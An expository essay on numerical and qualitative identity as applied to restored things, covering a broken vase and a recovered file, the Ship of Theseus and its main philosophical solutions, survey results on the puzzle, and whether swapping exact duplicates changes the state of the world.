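# Numerical and Qualitative Sameness of Restored States

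## Two senses of "the same" and the ways of putting something back

A restored state is a condition of things that someone has brought back after a loss or a mistake. Whether things are then the same as before depends partly on the facts and partly on what "same" means. English speakers use the word for two relations, which philosophers call numerical identity and qualitative identity.

Suppose vase A stands in a hallway and its exact duplicate, vase B, sits in a cupboard. On Tuesday someone knocks A to the floor, sweeps the pieces into a box and puts B on the stand. A visitor who saw the hallway on Monday and returns on Wednesday notices no change. Now suppose a student accidentally deletes a thesis chapter and restores it, character for character, from last night's backup. Many people would probably say that the chapter is back but vase A is not. Yet in both cases something exactly like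 the lost item has taken its place, so we need some vocabulary to explain why people judge the cases differently.

### One thing, or two things alike

Numerical identity is the relation each thing has to itself and to nothing else. Qualitative identity is exact likeness, which two distinct things can share. In an example from *Identity & identities*, a driver who spots her car in a parking lot is judging numerical identity. If the car beside it is the same model in the same colour and condition, the two are "the same car" in the qualitative sense, but they are numerically distinct.

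The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* treats qualitative identity as a matter of degree. A poodle and a Great Dane have some of it because both are dogs, and two poodles have more. The encyclopedia's *Identity Over Time* (2005) uses the term slightly differently, to mean exact resemblance, which is the sense that fits vase B.

Numerical and qualitative sameness can each hold without the other. A cold pan that has been heated is numerically the same pan, though it is no longer just as it was. B on the stand is a different vase from A, even though it is just as A was. People easily confuse the two relations. *One—But Not the Same* describes an experiment by Tobia (2015) in which participants were more willing to call someone the same person after a moral improvement than after a moral decline. Critics of this line of research objected that it failed to separate judgments of numerical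 identity from judgments of similarity. A participant who answers "she's not the same person any more" may only mean that she has changed a great deal.

### Leibniz's law and its converse

The standard tool for showing that there are two things and not one is Leibniz's law: if *a* is *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. In symbols,

*a* = *b* → for every property *F*, if *Fa* then *Fb*.

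People mostly use it in reverse. If they find even one thing that is true of *a* and false of *b*, they conclude that *a* and *b* are distinct. For example, on Tuesday evening A is lying in a box in pieces and B is not, so B is not A.

The comparison has to keep track of time, or else every change would turn one thing into two. That A was whole on Monday and in pieces on Tuesday is no evidence of a second vase, because both facts are facts about A. What matters is whether A and B differ on the same day. (How one thing can have different properties at different times is a puzzle of its own, and theories of persistence, which try to explain how things last through change, disagree about it.)

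The converse principle is the identity of indiscernibles: if whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*, then *a* is *b*. It is trivial if "whatever is true" includes being identical with *a*. It is contested if the phrase covers only how things are and not which things they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* draws this distinction. In 1952, the philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres with the same diameter, colour and temperature. If such a universe is possible, two distinct things can be alike in all those ways.

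The vase case does not depend on who is right about the spheres. The converse principle would matter only to someone arguing that A and B are one vase because they are alike, and there were plainly two vases before the accident. On the strongest version of the principle, no two objects share even all their internal qualities, so there are no exact duplicates. Leibniz thought that two leaves which look perfectly alike might still differ imperceptibly, and likewise one of two Pepsi cans might have an extra atom. A reader who finds this persuasive can take "exact duplicates" to mean "objects so alike that no one can tell them apart", and B will still be a different vase from A.

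### What a duplicate matches and what it misses

An object's intrinsic properties are those it has purely because of how it is itself. Mass is the usual example, while weight is extrinsic because it also depends on what else is around. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), held that perfect duplicates share their intrinsic properties but differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ. *Intrinsic Properties and Relations* defines duplicates as things that share the same purely qualitative intrinsic properties, and counts two things as duplicates if and only if they do. Each notion is therefore explained using the other, a circularity that matters more in metaphysics than for everyday objects such as a vase.

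Two groups of extrinsic properties matter for putting things back. Relational properties, in the sense used here, are those that depend on how a thing is related to other things, such as being in the hallway or being next to the mirror. (Strictly, a relational property can also be intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms involves a relation, but only between parts of the same body.) Historical properties are those a thing has because of its past. A cup that has lost its handle has the property of having formerly had a handle, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A potter could make a handleless cup that matched the damaged one atom for atom, but the new cup would lack that property because it never had a handle.

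B has the same intrinsic properties as A because it is a duplicate. It does not match A's relational properties while it sits in the cupboard, but it gains many of them when someone moves it to the stand. It cannot gain A's full history, though it may share parts of it if the same potter made both vases on the same afternoon. B is not the vase that stood in the hallway on Monday and cannot become it.

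An object's extrinsic properties can also change without any change in the object itself. When A breaks, B becomes the last survivor of the pair, though nothing has happened to B. The philosopher Peter Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change. The stock example is Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment Socrates died, wherever she was.

### Types and tokens

Files also require a distinction between types and tokens. A type is a pattern that can occur many times, and a token is one particular occurrence of it. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving his daughter a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types and four word tokens. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906, remarking that a printed page will have about twenty *the*s although English has only one word "the".

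The student's chapter, taken as a sequence of characters, is a type, and its physical trace on a particular drive is a token of that type. When the student deletes the file, the student loses a token. No one can erase the type (Peirce held that a word in this sense cannot even lie visibly on a page), and a computer can make more tokens as long as one survives somewhere. When the student says that the chapter is back, this is true of the type, which is normally all the student wanted.

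Vases, like files, have types as well as tokens. A and B are two tokens of one design, and a shop's catalogue might list them as a single item. Liebesman makes the same point about cars. In one legitimate sense, a factory that produces only Honda Civics produces exactly one car. The verdicts on the vase and the chapter differ because people usually count heirlooms by the token and documents by the type.

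Programmers use both relations. In *Testing identity*, Cafiero (2025) gives two Python variables the same value, 12345678987654321. Python's equality test, `==`, returns true for the pair, but its identity test, `is`, returns false because the variables refer to separate objects with different identification numbers.

### Repair, replacement, copying and reversal

Repairing something means mending the original. If someone takes A's pieces out of the box and glues them together, the result on most views is A, with cracks. Files can be repaired too. On many systems, deleting a file removes only the entry that points to its data. If a recovery tool rebuilds that entry before anything overwrites the data, it has mended the original token.

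Replacement means putting another existing thing in the original's place. B on the stand is a replacement. For the student, replacement would mean plugging in a second drive that already held the same chapter.

Restoration from a copy makes a new token from a stored record, which is how the backup works. The vase could also be restored this way if the owner had scanned A before the accident and a workshop cast a new vase, C, from the scan. C would be distinct from both A and B, and would not have existed before the casting. People keep backups far more often than they keep scans of their vases, which is probably part of why the two cases feel so different.

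Exact reversal is more demanding, and physicists have thought hardest about what it requires. Uffink's *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* distinguishes two senses of reversibility. The first is retracing a process step by step in the opposite order, and the second is returning to the initial state by any route. Max Planck was concerned with the second, and he insisted that a complete recovery has to include the surroundings. If *s* stands for the system and *Z* for its environment, with subscripts *i* for initial and *f* for final, then a process from ⟨*s*ᵢ, *Z*ᵢ⟩ to ⟨*s*𝒻, *Z*𝒻⟩ is reversible in Planck's sense only if some other process, available in the actual world, leads from ⟨*s*𝒻, *Z*𝒻⟩ back to ⟨*s*ᵢ, *Z*ᵢ⟩.

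The restoration in the hallway falls far short of this standard. The fall dented the floor and warmed it very slightly, and B's shelf in the cupboard is now empty. The backup fails the standard too, since the drive has done extra work, the system log is longer, and the student has had a stressful half hour. Both restorations bring back something that matches *s* but leave *Z* different.

Even if a complete recovery did happen, with the shards back together, the floor smooth again and every memory of the accident gone, it would still be true that A broke on Tuesday. Whether that fact makes the present state different from Monday's depends on what a state is.

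### States are descriptions

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines a state as "any well-defined condition or property that can be recognised if it occurs again". Principia Cybernetica Web's *State* also quotes a later definition of his, the set of numerical values that a system's variables have at a given instant. Both definitions leave open which conditions or variables to use, as Ashby acknowledges. A real pendulum has a length and a position, but also a temperature, a chemical make-up, a film of moisture and some bacteria. Nobody studies all of these, so for Ashby a system is a list of variables that an investigator has picked out from the thing, and a state is a description of the thing in terms of those variables.

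The choice of variables can leave out one that matters. Ashby's pendulum is 40 cm long, and the experimenter describes it by its angle alone. Released from 30°, it is at 10° a quarter of a second later and at −24° a quarter of a second after that. The experimenter then releases it from 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. Described by angle alone, the pendulum is in the same state both times it is at 10°, yet it moves to different angles because the first time it was already moving. If the description also includes angular velocity, the two states are different and the contradiction goes away.

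A state equality test is the rule a person or program uses to decide whether two states count as the same. Ashby's test requires every component of one description to equal the corresponding component of the other, so (4, 3, 8, 2) and (4, 3, 8, 1) do not match. But no test can detect a difference that the vocabulary leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a theory whose vocabulary is too limited to distinguish between people with the same income. Within that theory, "has the same income as" behaves exactly like "is identical with". The American philosopher W. V. Quine suggested reading such a theory as being about income groups instead of people, much as a shop's catalogue can be read as being about designs instead of vases.

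Whether the hallway is in the same state on Monday and Wednesday depends on the description. The states match if it records only that an intact blue vase is on the stand, but differ if it records that the vase is A, which is true only on Monday. If the description also counts how many times A has broken, Monday's state can never return after a break, even with Planck's complete recovery, because the count only goes up. The dispute over haecceitism, the view that two possible situations can differ only in which individual plays which role, is about whether a complete description would register the exchange of two intact duplicates. Reachability, meaning how surely or how soon an agent can get from one state to another, likewise has no definite value until we specify what counts as arriving.

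"Are things as they were?" therefore contains three questions: whether this is the same object, whether this is the same state of the world, and whether everything of value has come back.

The answers need not agree. With B on the stand, the object is different, and whether the state matches depends on how it is described. A hotel with two hundred such vases has lost the price of one, but an owner whose grandmother carried A across a border may find that B makes up for very little of the loss. The student has a new token of the old chapter, with the same content but perhaps a different date stamp, and has very likely lost nothing, unless the student wrote something good after the backup ran. Gluing A gives the owner the same object in a visibly different state, which might console the grandchild but not a dealer. If the repair needs so much filler that little of the old vase is left, it is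 doubtful whether it is even the same object.

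## Repaired, rebuilt and reassembled things: the Ship of Theseus

A restorer who mends vase A adds some glue and perhaps a little filler. After enough accidents and repairs, none of the original pottery might be left. The classic example of such a change is the thirty-oared ship in which the hero Theseus sailed home from Crete. According to the Greek biographer Plutarch, the Athenians preserved it by replacing its planks as they decayed. Some philosophers held that it was still the same ship, and others that it was not.

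In *The Ship of Theseus*, an extract from his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), Thomas Hobbes added a second ship to the puzzle. He imagined a man who kept the old planks as the Athenians removed them, and later put them back together in the same order. Hobbes thought the reassembled ship would "without doubt" be the ship that Theseus sailed. But if the repaired ship in the harbour is also that ship, then two ships are one ship, which he called absurd.

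In what follows, "the original ship" is the one Theseus sailed, "the repaired ship" is the one the Athenians end up with, and "the reassembled ship" is the one the collector puts together from the old planks.

### Four premises that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes from four claims:

1. Gradual repair preserves identity, so the original ship is the repaired ship.
2. Reassembly from the same parts preserves identity, so the original ship is the reassembled ship.
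3. There are two ships at the end, so the repaired ship is not the reassembled ship.
4. Identity is transitive: if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*.

If the repaired ship and the reassembled ship are both the original ship, then by transitivity they are the same ship, which contradicts the claim that there are two.

The rules about repair and reassembly each look harmless on their own. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with everyday cases. A wall stays the same wall while a builder gradually replaces its bricks, and a watch stays the same watch when someone takes it apart, cleans it and puts it back together. Both rules can apply to one object without trouble. Engineers take the research submarine *Alvin* completely apart every few years, and by now they have replaced every component at least once. The rules conflict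 only when somebody keeps the old parts and builds something with them.

It is hard to deny that there are two ships, since two crews could sail them in opposite directions. Transitivity is also hard to give up, because it follows from Leibniz's law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the proof. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, but *a* is not *c*, then *b* has a property that *a* lacks, being identical with *c*. So *a* is not *b*, which contradicts the first assumption. Most answers to the puzzle therefore dispute the rule about repair or the rule about reassembly.

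### Continuity under a kind

In *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, David Wiggins (1967) argued that to follow a thing through time, we have to know what kind of thing it is. The relevant kinds are those a thing belongs to for as long as it exists, such as horse, but not child, since a child grows up and still exists. Each such kind has a criterion for when an earlier member is the same thing as a later one. Roughly, they are the same if a continuous path through space and time connects them and something of that kind exists at every point along it.

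A path like that leads from the original ship to the repaired one but not to the reassembled one, because for years the reassembled ship's planks were only a growing stack of timber. Anyone who reasons this way gives up the general rule that reassembly preserves identity. Brian Smart called this solution obvious in the 1970s. Wiggins was less comfortable with the case and in 1980 called it "irreclaimably paradoxical".

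Applied strictly, the criterion gives odd results for smaller objects. A box of shards is not a vase, so a restorer who glues A together has made a new vase out of old pottery. The criterion also implies that a watch taken apart for cleaning becomes a different watch when it is reassembled, since a tray of gears is not a watch, and hardly anyone would accept this second result.

The natural reply is that different kinds of object can survive different interruptions. Adriaenssen and Alma (2021), in *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*, remark that ships may not survive being dismantled, but that flat-pack furniture is meant to. Watchmakers also design watches to be taken apart for servicing, so it makes sense to count the gears on the tray as a watch in pieces. Nobody designs a vase to come apart, which makes A a harder case, though a restorer would normally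 claim to have mended the vase rather than made a new one.

But the collector could make the same argument and call the stack of planks a ship in pieces. To rule this out, a defender of continuity would probably point out that the Athenians had a ship in the harbour the whole time. That reply makes the identity of the reassembled ship depend on whether there is another candidate for being the original.

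### The closest continuer

The American philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of identity takes competing candidates into account. Cooper (2008) explains in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* that, on this theory, something at an earlier time is the same as something at a later time if and only if the later thing is its closest continuer. Closeness depends on how continuous the two are along several weighted dimensions. For a ship, these might be its material and its working structure, which Cooper suggests arguably have equal weight.

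Suppose closeness to the original ship is scored with weight *w* on structure and 1 − *w* on material. If the repaired ship gets 1 for structure and 0 for material, and the reassembled ship gets the reverse, their total scores are *w* and 1 − *w*. The repaired ship is the original if *w* is above one half, and the reassembled ship is the original if *w* is below one half. At exactly one half the two tie, so neither is *the* closest continuer. On Nozick's theory, the original ship then no longer exists, even though it has two good successors.

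Nozick thus denies that the rules about repair and reassembly hold unconditionally. Repair or reassembly preserves identity if nothing else continues the original as well or better. The cleaned watch and the glued vase have no competitors, so they are the originals. Vase B does not compete with the glued vase, however perfect it looks, because nothing about B comes from A.

Critics object that whether *x* is *y* should depend only on *x* and *y*. Suppose structure has greater weight than material. If the Athenians had taken the ship apart without putting in new planks, the collector would have ended up with Theseus's ship. Because they did put in new planks, the collector has a different ship, although his timber and carpentry are the same in both cases. Nozick's defenders can answer that many facts about a thing depend on what happens elsewhere, as when Xanthippe became a widow at the moment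 Socrates died. But Xanthippe existed either way, whereas events in the harbour determine whether the object in the collector's yard is centuries old or brand new. That may be acceptable for ships, but it is harder to accept for persons.

### Essential parts

Roderick Chisholm, an American metaphysician, rejected the rule about repair. He held that things have their parts essentially, so *a* is strictly *b* only if they have all their parts in common. On this view, the Athenians lost the original ship when they replaced the first plank. Afterwards they had a succession of different objects, each of which stood in for the ship for a while. Chisholm used a distinction from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler to say that the repaired ship is the original only in a "loose and popular" sense. If either ship is strictly the original, it is the reassembled one.

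A watch that gets all its old gears back but has one new spring is strictly a different watch. If the restorer of vase A loses a single chip, the restored vase is not strictly A. Even if every shard is back in place, the question remains whether a quantity of matter continues to exist while it is scattered. Chisholm's views on this changed over the years.

Hobbes had already reached a similar conclusion about ships by a different argument. He held that whether something is the same depends on what we call it. An old man is the same man as the boy he once was but not the same body, and a river is the same river as long as it flows from the same spring, whatever water is in it. But "ship" signifies matter in a certain shape, so a ship stays the same only as long as its matter does. After some planks are replaced, it is "partly the same, and partly not the same".

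Strict identity seems unworkable as a standard for everyday life. If it is what counts, nobody owns the same car after changing a tyre, and nobody can return a borrowed boat after replacing a plank. Hobbes raised this kind of objection to the view that sameness is always sameness of matter. Human bodies constantly change their matter, so on that view the man who is punished would never be the man who sinned.

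Chisholm could reply that ownership and promises need only the loose kind of identity. A difficulty, according to the encyclopedia, is that we already need ordinary kinds such as *ship* to know which successions of objects amount to one ship, yet Chisholm regarded ordinary ships as logical constructions, not real objects. There seems to be no reason to rule out countless other successions that fit no kind anyone has a word for.

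### Temporal parts

David Lewis started from a more general problem about change. A metal plate can be round at one time and square later, but nothing can be both round and square. Lewis rejected the answer that the plate is round-at-one-time and square-at-another, because it makes shape a relation to times, and he was sure that shape is an intrinsic property. Since an object can easily have a round part and a square part, he concluded that objects have parts in time as well as in space, and that the plate has a round temporal part and a square one. His critics have several other solutions. One is to attach the time to the *having* of the property instead of to the property itself, so that the plate has-at-the-earlier-time plain roundness.

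If Lewis is right, the history of Theseus's ship is shaped like a Y. The stem consists of the temporal parts before the first plank was removed. One branch leads to the repaired ship and the other to the reassembled ship. The stem and the first branch make up one ship, which persists through gradual repair, while the stem and the second branch make up another, which persists through reassembly. Lewis therefore rejects the assumption that Theseus sailed only one ship. He can keep all four claims in some form, provided that "the original ship" refers to different things in the claims about repair and reassembly.

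That assumption is hard to give up, because it seems absurd that the number of ships Theseus was standing on should depend on what somebody did with scrap timber long afterwards. Lewis answers that we usually count overlapping things as one while they overlap. For example, a driver on a stretch of road that carries two numbered routes is, in the ordinary sense, on one road.

The philosophers Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley prefer a version that avoids the double count, in which the word "ship" refers to a momentary stage. When we say that the ship will be in the harbour tomorrow, we mean that the harbour will then contain a counterpart of the present stage, that is, a stage suitably related to it. The single ship that Theseus sailed has both later ships as counterparts, so it *will be* each of them. This does not make the later ships identical to each other, because being a counterpart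 is not identity and need not be transitive. On this view, however, the thing we call a ship exists, strictly speaking, for only an instant.

Another objection, which draws on work by Frank Jackson, applies to both versions. No momentary stage is identical with any earlier one, so if objects consist of stages, the universe is constantly losing its contents and gaining new ones. Whether this happens seems to be a question for physicists to investigate, not one to settle in advance with a theory of ships.

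The theory allows many candidates for the glued vase. Many believers in temporal parts hold that any collection of objects makes up a further object. If so, one object includes A's stages before the fall, the shards in the box and the mended vase, and a shorter one ends when A hits the floor. The same is true of the watch, whether or not its afternoon on the tray is included. Speakers determine which of these objects they mean by "the vase" or "the watch", and for the watch they clearly mean the longer one.

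### Relative identity

Peter Geach denied that there is any such thing as being simply "the same". On his view, *a* can only be the same *something* as *b*, and *a* and *b* can be the same *F* but different *G*s. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002), someone who flies with an airline twice in a year is one person, but the airline may count two passengers.

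A follower of Geach can say that the repaired ship is the same *ship* as the original, and that the reassembled ship is the same *collection of planks*. Transitivity holds within a kind, so if *a* is the same ship as *b*, and *b* is the same ship as *c*, then *a* is the same ship as *c*. But this view gives up unrestricted transitivity, so "same ship" and "same collection of planks" can't be combined to derive a contradiction. Similarly, the glued vase is the same pottery as A, and whether it is the same vase depends on the criterion for vases. The cleaned watch is the same collection of parts and, in the ordinary sense of the word, the same watch.

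The main worry about relative identity is that it conflicts with Leibniz's law. Suppose a potter squashes a clay statue into a ball. The statue and the ball are the same lump of clay, so if being the same lump is a kind of identity, whatever is true of one should be true of the other. But the earlier object is the same statue as itself, and the ball is not the same statue as anything. Geach responded that what we can tell apart depends on our vocabulary. A theory that can only describe lumps cannot distinguish the statue from the ball, just as the theory in the previous section could not distinguish people with the same income. On this approach, being the same lump guarantees only that the statue and the ball share the properties the lump theory can express.

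Wiggins agreed with Geach that we need to ask "the same *what*?", but thought that identity is always the same relation. He first submitted the material of his 1967 book to a journal under the title "The Absoluteness of Identity".

Geach's approach also helps less when both candidates belong to the same kind and have equally good claims. If an amoeba divides, each half has an equally good claim to be the same *amoeba* as the parent. Hobbes thought that the reassembled ship, if it existed, would be the same *ship* as the original. Anyone who shares his intuition and also thinks that the repaired ship is the same ship faces the contradiction again.

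### Convention and indeterminacy

Everyone in this debate can agree on where each plank was on each day, so some philosophers suspect that the only question left is how to use the words "same ship". On this view, people have one rule for repairs and another for reassembly, and the two conflict so rarely that nobody has had to decide which takes priority. If a harbour authority has to issue a single registration, it can drop either rule for that purpose. Usage has already settled the case of the cleaned watch. The glued vase is less clear, and an insurer might define "total loss" in the policy to avoid disputes.

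An obvious objection is that no one can destroy a ship by redefining a word. If Athens passes a law on Tuesday in favour of the collector, the ship in the harbour does not cease to exist. The conventionalist can agree, since the law only changes which object the phrase "Theseus's ship" picks out. But this requires several objects that the phrase could refer to, including at least one that Theseus sailed and that later ended up in the collector's yard. The reply fits well with the view that objects have temporal parts. It is much less convincing from someone who thinks that Theseus had only one thing under him that could be called a ship.

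A more radical suggestion is that the identity *itself* is indeterminate, and not just our words. In 1978, Gareth Evans published a short argument against this. In outline:

1. Suppose it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*.
2. It is not indeterminate whether *a* is *a*.
3. So *a* has a property that *b* lacks, namely being determinately identical with *a*.
4. By Leibniz's law, *a* is not *b*.

The answer to the supposedly open question is therefore no. Defenders of indeterminate identity have challenged several steps of the argument. One reply is that it shows at most that *a* is not *determinately* identical with *b*, which they already claimed. If Evans is right, "is this the original ship?" can still lack a definite answer, but only because "the original ship" does not refer to anything definite, which people can fix by deciding what they mean by it.

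### Interrupted existence

So far, nothing has clearly gone out of existence and come back. John Locke ruled this out in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He argued that two things of the same kind cannot be in the same place at the same time, and that one thing cannot be in two places at once. The time and place at which a thing begins therefore distinguish it from everything else of its kind, and "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence". A thing that came back after ceasing to exist would have a second beginning.

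The watch on the tray is a difficult case for this principle. Locke described a watch as a fit organisation of parts for a certain end, and loose gears have no such organisation. If the watch ceased to exist when it was taken apart, then by Locke's principle the watchmaker has given the customer a new watch made from the old parts. We can avoid that conclusion by saying that the watch existed all along, in pieces, which keeps the principle but loosens the definition. Or we can say that the watch ceased to exist and then returned, and give up the principle. Most owners would presumably say that the watch existed in pieces.

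In the other, more extreme test, suppose someone grinds vase A to powder and a workshop puts every atom back where it was. The result, D, has all of A's matter and exactly A's old shape. Hobbes held that a body is the same whether its parts are together or dispersed, and that a ship is matter in a certain shape. If vases are like ships, D is A. Locke was stricter. Alston and Bennett, in *Locke on People and Substances*, describe him as an essentialist about the parts of masses, because he held that a mass of atoms becomes a different mass if it gains or loses even one. He also held that it stays the same mass while its atoms "exist united together", however jumbled they are. That condition fails once the powder has scattered, so D seems to have a new beginning and therefore to be a new vase.

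Many people will feel that the watch survives and the ground vase does not, although each gets all its old matter back. One difference is how much the parts still show about how to reassemble the whole. The gears of a watch fit together in only one way, and the broken edges of shards show where each one goes, but the powder could just as well become a bowl. To make D, the workshop needs a record of where every atom was, so D is partly restored from a copy, even though its matter is original. That may explain the feeling, but it does not prove that D is not A.

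Hobbes first used the ship in an argument about this issue. Adriaenssen and Alma reconstruct his dispute with his friend Thomas White, an English Aristotelian who argued in 1642 that nature never produces the same individual twice. White's main argument was that each thing depends on the whole chain of causes that produced it, and a different chain would have produced a different thing. Nothing that comes later can have the same chain as A, because by then A is part of the world's history. D's chain, for example, includes the grinding of A, which A's own chain did not include.

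White's argument relies on a very strong premise. Adriaenssen and Alma point out that this premise implies that a footprint depends on a speck of dust ten miles away, and that the same footprint could not have appeared even a second later. White's spokesman in the dialogue does little to defend the premise.

Hobbes replied that a ship ceases to be a ship when someone takes it apart, but if the same planks are then put back together as before with the same nails, the result is the same ship because its matter is numerically the same. In the same treatise, he had also argued that a ship ceases to exist when it loses a part it needs for sailing, and that fitting a new part produces a different ship of the same kind. Adriaenssen and Alma find these passages inconsistent, because the argument about the missing part requires continuity for a ship to remain the same, while the argument about dismantling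 requires only the same matter in the same arrangement. By 1655 Hobbes had settled on sameness of matter and arrangement as the criterion. This lets him say consistently that a ship can cease to exist and return, but it also means that a ship with one new plank is only partly the same.

He also objected to White that circumstances never stay the same, so if a thing's identity depended on its circumstances, nothing would last longer than a moment and courts would always punish someone other than the thief. The objection fails because White tied a thing's identity to the circumstances in which it *began*, and a thing can keep those for as long as it exists.

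### What people judge

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, asked people around the world about a version of Hobbes's story. John, a woodworker, built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He kept the old planks in his shed, and last month he assembled them according to his original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, but they disagree about which boat it is. Suzy thinks it is the boat John has maintained, and Andy thinks it is the one built from the original planks. Participants said whom they agreed with, and most also rated their certainty from 0 to 100.

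The researchers collected answers from 2,722 people in 22 locations, using translations into 17 languages. They left out 296 people who got a comprehension question wrong. Of the remaining 2,426, 64% chose the repaired boat.

The results varied a good deal from place to place. In Italy, 82% chose the repaired boat, while in Mongolia the split was even. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat with the original planks. So did 63% of Bedouin participants in Israel, but there were only 38 of them, so that result could easily have arisen by chance. The samples also differed in more than culture. For example, the Italian participants were students, unlike the Nasa participants. The percentages are therefore not a reliable ranking of national views.

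People on both sides were confident, with an average certainty of about 79 in each group. Careful thinkers did not converge on an answer. The repaired boat was chosen by 76% of participants who got none of the three questions right on a test of reflective reasoning, compared with 58% of those who got all three right.

Rose and colleagues concluded that people have two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and weigh them differently. They called the case a genuine puzzle, but one that people can solve to their own satisfaction.

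Campdelacreu and colleagues objected that the study had measured the wrong thing, because a puzzle should pull each person in two directions, whereas these data show different people confidently disagreeing. Readers also disagree about who writes the novels published under the name Elena Ferrante, and nobody thinks this threatens the transitivity of identity. Participants could choose only Suzy or Andy, so their answers could not reveal an inner conflict. Campdelacreu and colleagues recommended adding answers such as "both", "neither" and "I do not know", and presenting a repaired wall and a reassembled watch first so that participants would see which rules were in conflict.

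Five later experiments with English speakers in Britain and the United States did offer "both" and "neither" as answers. "Both" was the most common answer in every experiment, chosen by 44% to 71% of participants. Depending on the experiment, this answer said that there is a sense in which each boat is Drifter, that the participant felt inclined to call each boat Drifter, or that it makes sense to call each boat Drifter. This is much better evidence that individuals are inclined to apply both rules, at least among English speakers.

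The same participants then had to pick one boat. When John's friends wanted Drifter for an outing, 66% picked the repaired boat. When they wanted it for an exhibition in a maritime museum, with the rest of the story unchanged, participants split evenly. In a shorter story about a ship, with no borrowers, 68% favored the original parts. If purpose and wording can change the answers this much, the 64% in the international study partly reflects the use of a story in which somebody wants to go rowing.

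Judgements like these are good evidence about how people use "same boat", but Rose and colleagues did not claim to have found out which boat is Drifter. How much the judgements bear on that question depends on which theory is right. For a conventionalist they matter a lot, because usage gives the words their meaning, and the divided answers suggest that usage has left this case open. Chisholm could accept every percentage and say that the participants were talking about loose identity. Someone who thinks the ship's identity is a fact independent of how people talk can treat a majority judgement as a reason to re-examine a theory that contradicts it, but not as a refutation.

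## Whether exchanging two exact duplicates changes the state of the world

Suppose two intact blue vases are exact duplicates. Vase A is on its stand in the hallway and vase B is in the cupboard. During the night a houseguest swaps them, turning each one to face the way the other had faced. The vases have certainly moved, but it is harder to say whether the house is in a new state, because any description that fits the evening also fits the next morning, unless it mentions which vase is which.

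A property is purely qualitative if it involves no particular individual. Being a homeowner is purely qualitative, but owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor, is not, because it involves one particular house. *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* (Adams, 1979) uses this example, and also revived the medieval word "haecceity", or thisness, for the property of being identical with one particular individual. Haecceitism is the view that the world could have been different non-qualitatively without being different qualitatively (*Haecceitism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). Anti-haecceitists deny this, holding that the qualitative facts also settle which individual is which.

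Both sides agree that the houseguest's swap produces a different history, because a history in which somebody moves vases at night differs qualitatively from one in which everybody sleeps. A proper test of their disagreement compares two complete histories that are qualitatively identical. In one, vase A stands in the hallway from the start. In the other, B has exactly the locations and qualities that A has in the first, and A has B's. Haecceitists can count these as two ways for the world to be, while anti-haecceitists count one. The houseguest's swap raises the same issue about the world at a single moment.

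Leibniz wrote to Samuel Clarke, an English defender of absolute space, that "two states indiscernible from each other are the same state", a principle he applied to moments as well as worlds. They disagreed about whether God could have put the whole material universe somewhere else in space, with everything in it arranged the same way. Leibniz thought that this would change nothing.

Intuitions about smaller things conflict. The philosopher Graeme Forbes asked readers to suppose that everything is as it actually is, except that the steel tower in Paris is a different tower, with the same metal, designer and history. He suggested that this seems unintelligible. Yet it is easy to think that the younger of two twins could have been the older one, with everything else unchanged.

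### Two spheres and nothing else

Arguments about exchanging duplicates usually start with Max Black's universe of two iron spheres, discussed earlier as a challenge to the identity of indiscernibles. Black wrote his paper as a dialogue between a defender of that principle and a critic. The defender proposes calling one sphere "a". The critic replies that nobody can name a sphere without first picking it out, and that a visitor who arrived to do so would make it a different case from the one he described. The defender points out that each sphere is some distance from the other and no distance from itself, and the critic answers that this is true of both. The defender also complains that if undetectable duplicates are possible, a person might have nine left hands and never know.

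Adams thought the two spheres were possible, and concluded that being this sphere cannot consist in having certain qualitative features, since the other sphere has all of them too. He therefore called thisness "primitive". He then named the spheres Castor and Pollux and compared two possible worlds. In one, Castor ceases to exist at a certain time and Pollux goes on forever. In the other, Pollux ceases to exist and Castor goes on. These worlds do not differ qualitatively, but to somebody living on Castor, with an indiscernible twin on Pollux, the difference is between being annihilated and someone else being annihilated. Adams took this to show that the difference between the worlds is real.

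One response is to doubt that there were ever two spheres. Ian Hacking argued in 1975 that the same possible reality could equally well be described as a single sphere in a tightly curved space, where a traveller who goes straight ahead for two diameters returns to the same sphere. He insisted that merely asserting that there are two objects is not enough. Some later philosophers have said that Black's world contains one sphere that is in two places at once. In Calosi and Varzi's *Back to Black*, a continuation of Black's dialogue, the critic objects that someone who says this cannot distinguish such a world from one with a single sphere in one place.

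Adams argued that there could be two exactly similar spheres. Suppose one sphere contains a small chemical impurity that the other lacks. Nobody doubts that a universe with two *almost* indiscernible spheres is possible. It would be odd if removing the impurity made the universe impossible, or left only one sphere in it. He gave a similar argument about persons. He imagined a twin whose life differed from his own only in a dream at age 27, in which Adams saw a monster with ten horns and the twin saw one with seven. They were already two people at 22, so whether they were two could not depend on the dreams. This seems more convincing than simply insisting that we can imagine two such spheres, although it assumes that each twin could have had a slightly different dream.

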